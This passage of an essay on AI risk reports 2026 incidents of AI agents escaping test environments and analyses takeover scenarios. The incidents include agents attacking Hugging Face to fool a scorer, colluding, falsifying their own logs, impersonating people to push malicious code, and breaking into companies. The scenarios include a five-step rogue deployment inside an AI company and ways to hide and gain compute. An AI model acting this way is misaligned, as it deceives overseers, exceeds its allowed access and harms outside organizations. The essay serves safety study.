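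Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants with long records of very few serious accidents. They called these "high-reliability organizations" and found that their staff shared the habits of reporting their own mistakes, studying near misses and expecting to be surprised. A Texas university campus with two laboratories at the highest containment level appears to work similarly. It has published 69 incidents since 2002 in which workers may have been exposed to germs, and the director of one laboratory says that nobody working there has ever fallen ill, according to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases*.

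Both sides chose evidence that favoured their conclusions. Perrow studied accidents, which show that careful organizations can fail but not how often they do. His opponents studied organizations that had already succeeded, and without comparing them with ones that had failed, they could not be sure that the organizations' habits caused the success. NASA had some of the best engineers in the world, but in 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger despite evidence of a possibly fatal flaw, and all seven people on board died.

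The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Perrow claims that accidents will happen sooner or later, which is true of almost any failure rate above zero. Airlines cut their rate of fatal accidents by more than a third in a decade and still had eight in 2025. Good habits can evidently make accidents much rarer without ending them. That is enough in aviation, where each accident does limited harm, but Perrow's argument is a serious objection even to a very well-run organization if society might not recover from a single accident.

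### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Airlines achieved their current safety record by learning from many accidents, which the industry and often the passengers survived. Of the 51 accidents in 2025, 43 killed nobody. AI developers can learn from minor failures in the same way. But if severe AI failures are as rare as reactor core melts, there will be too few to show whether safeguards are improving, and developers will have to rely on calculations that may leave out the most important cause of failure.

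Engineers can measure how often a reactor's pumps fail and use that rate in their calculations, because a pump is no more likely to fail when an operator looks away. They have no such rate for an AI system that looks for ways around its safeguards and chooses when to misbehave. Aviation's closest equivalent is deliberate interference with satellite navigation. IATA received 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and almost three times as many reports of false signals. Backup systems have helped keep flights safe, but the problem grew quickly despite the industry's decades of experience in preventing accidents.

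AI also changes much faster than aircraft or reactors. Air accident investigations routinely take more than a year. If investigating an AI failure took that long, the model would probably be out of use by the time it finished. If old accidents are a poor guide to the safety of a modernized reactor, as Siu and colleagues argue, past AI failures are an even worse guide to the safety of a new generation of AI.

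Because software can copy itself, germs are a better comparison than a wrecked reactor, which stays where it is. Many germs also multiply and spread, but distance can limit them in a way that it doesn't limit software. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the dose in the middle of the anthrax cloud at Sverdlovsk fell to a fortieth between 300 metres and 3 km from the laboratory. An AI system works just as well on another continent if it can find a powerful enough computer there.

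### Where AI is easier to make safe

Investigators of an AI failure can have far better evidence than the investigators in Sverdlovsk, who had to read gravestones, because developers can record everything an agent reads, writes and does. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends recording, for every action, the evidence behind it, how uncertain the system was, and which rule allowed it.

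Developers can also repeat an AI failure to study it, which engineers could not do with Chernobyl. If they have saved the model, its inputs and the random choices it made, they can rerun the episode, changing one detail at a time to see which change prevents the harm. They can do this thousands of times at little cost, then correct every copy they control within hours, whereas an airline may need years to modify its fleet. An exact repeat is harder if the agent was dealing with people or live websites, because developers must also reproduce their responses. A model that recognises the repeat as a test may also behave differently.

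These advantages help only if someone notices that something went wrong. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI system's mistake may look like good work. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that people come to trust a system more each time it seems to do well, even if they have never checked it properly, and that they may lose the ability to catch its errors.

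## What happened when AI systems got out of their test environments in 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organizations' computer systems during training or testing. The known damage counts as limited harm on the scale given earlier. The most serious case was a July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR have both published long investigations of the attack, so it is the best evidence so far of how a containment failure begins and how long people take to notice and stop it.

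### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers only the dates and questions that OpenAI agreed to, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

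OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
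| 8 July | Regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | OpenAI had restarted its security tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Security monitoring raised another alarm, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

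About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack first but didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the unknown attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

The alarm on 27 June is the most troubling entry because the monitoring worked. The staff who responded traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and learned that the agents were leaving one another messages, but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages, but within three days the agents had found another way to communicate. This case fits Cappelen and colleagues' worry about fallible people well, since the failure was in how people responded to the warning.

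OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents' actions. The alarm came at 12:03 and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI then had to find every job that was using the model or its close relatives. It reported that it had shut them all down by 23 July, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. All of this took place on computers that OpenAI controlled.

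### What the agents damaged

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private collections of source code and took credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private data and posted part of it publicly. They altered one private collection of code, but the change never reached the live product.

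The damage could have spread much further if the agents had tampered with the files that Hugging Face's users download. Rescana's *OpenAI autonomous agent exploits Hugging Face data pipeline* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered any public models, datasets or software packages. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products. The agents used an outside customer's account at the cloud company Modal as a base, but Modal says its own platform remained secure.

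METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had worked out how to produce the test's hidden texts within hours of finding one another, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hugging Face at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, Smalley reported in The Record.

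Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or wrong, but most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals suggest that training in good behaviour had some effect, but the training did not protect Hugging Face because the attackers did not need every agent's help.

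Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, and METR saw no case of them trying to deceive people. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Detailed records give investigators of AI failures an advantage over investigators of older disasters, but that advantage is smaller if the agent can edit the records.

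### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public products and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI used programs to scan chains of thought for misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it had not connected them to these tests. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

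In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That protection weakens as the number of agents grows. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into an outside company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If the agents share what they learn, the others can then use the same way in. Making each agent 100 times less likely to succeed lowers the 70% to 1.2%, but with 100,000 agents it would be back up to 63%.

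OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and had tuned the monitors used in its investigation to find this kind of behaviour. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

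OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", a failure with limited harm that shows a larger one is possible. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last warning shot.

### The cases that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The break-ins affected three organizations, the first in April. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with it.

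The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
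- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Two of the models did harm partly because they mistook the real world for a test. Researchers usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave well because of it. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

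Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (quoted in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). According to Mann, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it changed that company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). OpenAI reported its own case involving Irregular the same month (AAP, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*).

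Google's Gemini also broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular, according to *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) running record of such cases. Google says the model ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real. Errors in this one contractor's tests therefore exposed outsiders to models from four competing developers. This resembles a common-cause failure, because companies that seemed to be running separate tests were relying on the same supplier.

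After OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, one of its research models gained limited internet access on the weekend of 19 September. The company paused training for a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The day before that article, Fortune had reported that rogue OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's assurance about customer data had covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

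### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case with a clearer design in its *Incident Report* (2026). The experiment compared two simulated computer networks, one of them new. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to leave outside people and systems alone.

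In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and posed as them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on one person being alert.

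The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, much faster than OpenAI had managed nine days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a sandbox, because AISI itself had provided the internet connection. The agents still acted beyond the scope of the test, so this was a containment failure in the broad sense. The 8% figure is a poor estimate of how often released models would behave this way, because AISI had removed safeguards and set hard tasks, some with faulty instructions that made them look impossible. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. The lack of failures among the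 five other models is weak evidence of good behaviour, because 44 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 7% per run, by the rule for clean records given earlier.

### Poor security or unusually able models

One well-supported explanation for these cases is that companies neglected ordinary security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), prompted by Meta's incident, calls such misconfigurations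 "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Willison finds AISI's results entirely unsurprising because AISI had switched off the filters and let the agents use the internet.

The other explanation is that the models have become too capable and persistent for security practices that used to be adequate. The agents that reached Hugging Face found several previously unreported flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. They were also very persistent. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join in.

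Security specialists disagreed in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, published in August. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace argued that a model with a legitimate goal can still pursue it illegitimately, so developers must enforce limits through the surrounding computer systems instead of relying on the model to respect them. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed Anthropic's disclosure as marketing and suggested that worsening training data was making models less intelligent. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with agents that discover previously unknown flaws, or with METR's measurements, which show AI ability growing rapidly.

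TechRadar's explanation, that the models escape because their developers designed them to find and exploit weaknesses, can't be complete. In May, before the ExploitGym attack, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. Instead of reporting the problem, it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in this way, and that the behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Better isolation would have limited the harm without removing this tendency.

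The two explanations fit different cases. Irregular's tests failed because someone left an internet connection open, and a much weaker model could have used it. The attack on Hugging Face required unusual ability, but it also required staff to let a suspicious test continue. The September event is the best evidence that better security may not be enough, because OpenAI had just had two months and strong reasons to improve its defences. That evidence is still ambiguous, because OpenAI was upgrading parts of its research systems in late August and the model may have found a part that was not yet finished.

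As models become more capable, a reasonable practice can also become negligent. AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. A sandbox may become inadequate within months even if nobody changes it. If so, it is more useful to ask when a company last tested its practices against its newest model than whether those practices were normal.

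### How much the known cases reveal

The published figures imply very different failure rates per run:

- Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.
- About 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, which is somewhere between 0.7% and 3.5%.
- AISI found unauthorised action in 8% of runs, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate.

The gap is weak evidence about which organization is more careful, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and a hard task, while in many of the runs Anthropic reviewed, the model may never have had a route to a real company. OpenAI's agents recruited one another, so their 700 decisions were far from independent. None of these figures is a yearly rate or applies to released models with their normal safeguards. But they show that failures in this kind of test are much more common than the one in a million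 that safety engineers often aim for.

Someone who simply counts known incidents has a further problem, because many took months to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face detected the attack |
| AISI's tests | July | August | AISI's own monitoring |
| Claude at three organizations | From April | July | Anthropic searched old records |
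| Gemini at three companies | May | September | The Wall Street Journal contacted Google |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a site for sharing code | May | September | Outside researchers investigated |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | From May | September | Outside researchers investigated |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | From May | October | Wikimedia searched its own sites |

Google had known about its three cases since July and chose not to announce them, on the grounds that the model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). If delays of three to five months are typical, many failures from the autumn of 2026 are not yet public. A fall in known incidents since September would therefore not be evidence that safeguards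 had improved.

Some failures may never come to light. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organizations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, nobody would have counted those cases. The known cases alone are not enough to estimate how many failures go undiscovered. The most trustworthy failure rates come from reviews like AISI's, in which investigators examined every run in a fixed set, including those that had raised no alarm.

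People are also more likely to notice failures that do visible damage, so the public record probably understates the number of failures and overstates the share that are serious. Most of the missing careless errors are likely to be small, which is mildly reassuring. That reassurance doesn't extend to an AI system that deliberately hides what it does, which could be missing from the record however much harm it was able to do.

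## How much harm could one escape do?

Every known escape of 2026 did limited harm. To kill millions of people or permanently end human control, an escaped AI system would have to keep running, gain computing power or money, and avoid removal. The last step would be to obtain a means of mass harm or a lasting hold over people. In 2026 AI systems managed parts of the earlier steps, mostly for days at a time. The last step is the hardest to judge because no known system has tried it.

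Evidence that a system can take one step is not evidence that it can take the next, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this rule throughout. The paper uses failure-mode analysis, an engineering method that traces how a system could fail and which barriers would have to give way. It distinguishes three endings: everyone dies, civilization collapses beyond repair, or people survive, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose their influence over the future. On a path that runs through a disaster, an AI-related hazard does serious damage, the damage spreads, people fail to stop it, and civilization fails to recover. On another path, people hand more and more authority to AI, without any disaster, until they have no realistic way of taking it back.

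None of this requires an AI system to be conscious or hostile, since careless companies and malicious users can start the same chain. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities. They define a gap between what AI can do and what society can control, but admit that there is no common unit for measuring the two. Their analysis is more a checklist than a finding, but it is useful because people describing AI disasters often argue for one link in the chain at length and assume the others.

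An escaped system would have to succeed at several steps to cause a catastrophe, and a system that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Multiplying the average chances for each step can therefore greatly understate the risk. Suppose there are four steps, and that one escape in ten involves a very capable system with a 90% chance at each step, while the other nine involve systems with a 1% chance. About one escape in 15 would then end in catastrophe. The average chance per step is about 10%, but if every system had a 10% chance at each step, only one escape in 10,000 would end that way.

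### Running, paying and hiding

The models that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could eventually stop them by ending the jobs. A system can survive a shutdown by its developer only if there is a copy of its weights on other machines. Getting that copy is hard if the model is closed and well guarded, but the weights of an open-weight model are already public.

Running a copy takes computing power. If a server that can run one copy rents for $25 an hour, that copy would cost about $219,000 a year, which a competent thief could steal. A thousand copies would cost $219 million a year, and an income of that size is harder to hide. An AI could steal computing power instead, but the owner may notice. Hugging Face cut the July agents off from its servers within about two days. A little evidence also suggests that AI systems will go after money. A Chinese AI system secretly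 mined cryptocurrency early in 2026, according to AllMind's summary of *Rogue AI is already here*, an article by the AI researcher David Krueger.

A system without a body may also need human helpers. In 2026, agents tried to deceive people by inventing contributors in the AI Security Institute's tests, and OpenAI agents posed as the administrator of a German-language wiki, as Moody (2026) recounts on the news site Techdirt. Neither trick required superhuman persuasion. A system with money could also pay people who didn't know who was employing them.

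A rogue AI would find it harder to stay hidden than to get in. According to *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, a discussion on Physics Forums, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 judged that the models it studied could not hide evidence of going rogue on a large scale. METR also warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring. Four months later, the July agents were still writing openly about what they were doing, though some had begun to falsify their records.

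The longer a system has to hide, the more likely people are to notice it. If they have a 1% chance of noticing it each day, it has a 74% chance of staying hidden for a month, 16% for six months and under 3% for a year. If it can cut that daily chance to 0.1%, it has a 69% chance of staying hidden for the year. These figures assume that the chance each day is independent of the days before. In practice, people who have missed something for a month may be using tools that cannot detect it. They may also notice it and do nothing, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

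Even a hidden, well-funded system would need some way to harm or coerce people. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI expects the outcome to be much less catastrophic than people predict, because loss of control comes in degrees. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes him asking, "What coercive power will rogue AIs actually have?" The article answers that agents could seize the software behind banking, the electric grid and defence.

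That answer shows how agents could do great damage, but less clearly how they could rule. To coerce people, a system has to keep its threat credible while engineers work to disconnect it. It also has to avoid destroying what it needs, since shutting down the grid for long would cut power to its own data centres.

### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

An AI system that leaves its developer gives up some of the best computers in the world. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR described a route on which agents would not have to leave:

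1. Agents set up a "rogue deployment", a group of copies that keeps running on the company's computers without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might find them.
3. They draw newer, more capable models into the group and try to make them loyal to it.
4. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of future models.
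5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which puts the group in a position to seize power by force.

On this route, the company itself supplies the computing power and the money. Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She called the rest plausible but gave no date for it.

Cotra said the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to the newsletter Platformer. She was describing how far agents had moved beyond the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, not the probability of a takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test or look up the answers. By July, more than 1,000 agents were cooperating for days on ambitious plans to deceive a scorer. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale,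 cooperation, ambition and deceit could make agents try hard to keep a hidden deployment going.

Some of the evidence fits her route well. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Cotra was also surprised by how much the agents helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and several of them ended their runs early as a result. Developers therefore cannot assume that agents with separate tasks will each pursue only their own score.

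But "more than 50% of the way" isn't measured on any defined scale, and the rest may be harder. The July events are fairly good evidence that agents could soon get a foothold in a careless company. They provide very little evidence about whether a company would lose control of its own research, or whether an army would come to rely on a single group of models it could not replace. Those steps depend on choices people would make over months or years.

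The agents were also trying to fool a scorer, which is a much smaller goal than gaining power. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying hard to be stealthy or to pursue a long-term plan, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is possible, but hiding something from engineers for months is a different task from fooling a program for a week.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the explanation of the "swarm" relatively mundane and says that talk of AI going rogue really concerns one specific type of system built around a fairly simple program. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames OpenAI for taking a common technology, adding dangerous features and removing its restrictions. He compares this to a company sending experimental self-driving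 cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real problems.

Newport is right that OpenAI was negligent. This weakens the claim that the events in July showed a new drive in AI systems, but it doesn't make Cotra's first step less likely unless companies stop being negligent. A simple program can also do a lot of damage if the model it calls is capable enough.

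The investigation left out the evidence most relevant to her argument. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine how agents had earlier moved across OpenAI's own network, which bears most directly on whether agents could take hold inside a company. They also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse the records. Platformer reports that they saw no case of the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

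### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025 the research organization RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

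They examined three ways of doing it. The findings below come from Vermeer's account and from passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Means | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
| Engineered germs | Extinction is possible, and its likelihood unknown | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them |
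| Heating the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make huge amounts of very potent greenhouse gases in secret |

People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Combining methods would make extinction easier. If someone also used nuclear weapons against the surviving population centres, the disease would not have to be as deadly.

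RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive people or win their help, and the ability to keep running without them. The last requirement is very hard to meet at present, because data centres need people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips. A system that killed those people too early would soon stop working. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

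RAND's study is more reassuring about extinction than about catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed nine-tenths of humanity would not count as extinction under RAND's test, but it would still be the worst event in history. The hypothesis was also easy to defend because it claimed only that no scenario is *conclusively* an extinction threat, so evidence that AI *might* kill everyone would not refute it. Even so, RAND described the greenhouse-gas scenario as a potential refutation.

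The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that controlling a population doesn't require killing all of it. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that gained control in the same way could later kill everyone by any method, however slow. The Observatory also sees no reason an advanced system would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

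Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, so RAND left out what may be the easier route. But the Rotterdam figure of 0.01% makes control look too easy, because the Dutch surrendered when a German army was already in the country and could bomb other cities. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army, and the figure doesn't include what it would take to get one.

### The power people give to AI

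*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power rather than intelligence, because harm depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge.

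Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system leads to a loss of control only if its capability turns into power and that power then escapes control. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a capable enough system will get power anyway, so they try to give it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting power. Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An example of the danger is a widely used sepsis-detection program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

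They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, an escaped system would struggle to talk a technician into a suicidal act, but it could still hire one for a job that looks harmless.

The July attack fits their argument only in part. The agents took passwords nobody had given them and controlled outside servers, which nobody had intended, so an AI system can acquire power that no one granted. But OpenAI had chosen to run tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off and its monitors unconnected, so the power people leave unguarded matters as much as the power they grant.

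The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will be adopted slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Slow adoption in cautious fields such as hospitals would not slow the takeover Cotra describes, which begins inside an AI company, where staff can start using a new model before anyone else. The final step of her scenario depends on military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis because so much of it is secret.

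Since they expect some failures anyway, they put most weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They concede that one company's agent could cause disastrous data losses if it controlled nearly every consumer device, so they propose avoiding such concentration. Suppose one company runs the software for all of a country's hospitals and has a 1% chance per year of a failure that shuts everything down. If ten companies share the market equally, each with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one fails in a given year rises to almost 10%. But each failure affects only a tenth of the hospitals, and if the failures are independent, all ten companies will practically never fail together. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the country has more frequent setbacks that it can survive instead of rare disasters. If all ten companies built their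 software on the same AI model, however, a flaw in that model could still shut down every hospital's software at once.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan compared resilience with attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet controlling it has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival countries can match the leading models within months. They also acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new tool.

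In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the escapes at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, placing themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. In their original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan had already expected little from alignment and relied on limits outside the model. If they are right, the most useful response to the July escapes is to restrict what an agent can reach, even if its goals remain faulty.

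### When no single failure is the catastrophe

Ten separate companies offer less protection if all of them are slowly getting weaker. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions slowly wear down society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse that society cannot recover from. These disruptions might include false information, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, where each emission is trivial, and to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons.

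The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticize Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories* for treating a technical plateau as enough to save humanity. A plateau would be enough if the danger came from one extremely powerful AI system, but the danger from ordinary AI spread through interdependent banks, governments and armies may remain even after technical progress stops.

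Vredenburgh's model is a financial crisis, which no single bank has to plan or control. Over several decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. The system was becoming fragile, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually the system could no longer withstand a shock. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the strength of the whole system, as central banks now do by calculating how banks would cope with sudden losses. Nobody has yet developed a comparable test for a society that depends on AI.

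She also explains why a cautious regulator might approve many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator blocks any decision that adds more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, and companies propose 1,000 new uses of AI that each add 0.01%. The regulator approves them all, and the total risk comes to about 9.5%. It would have blocked them if it had considered them together, but the rule does not specify how many decisions to consider at once.

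The harm from escapes could accumulate in the same way. One escape might leave stolen passwords in circulation, another might leave a hidden fault in widely used code, and a third might lead staff to assume that alarms are usually harmless. Each would count as limited harm, but if a later escape brought down essential services, the earlier ones would have contributed to the catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is more convincing for disasters than for permanent collapse. Financial crises do great damage, but economies have recovered from them, and Vredenburgh's example ends with regulators adopting better tests. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air but not how close a society is to breaking down, so the hypothesis is hard to test and the danger, if real, is easy to miss.

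### Nuisance, disaster or final

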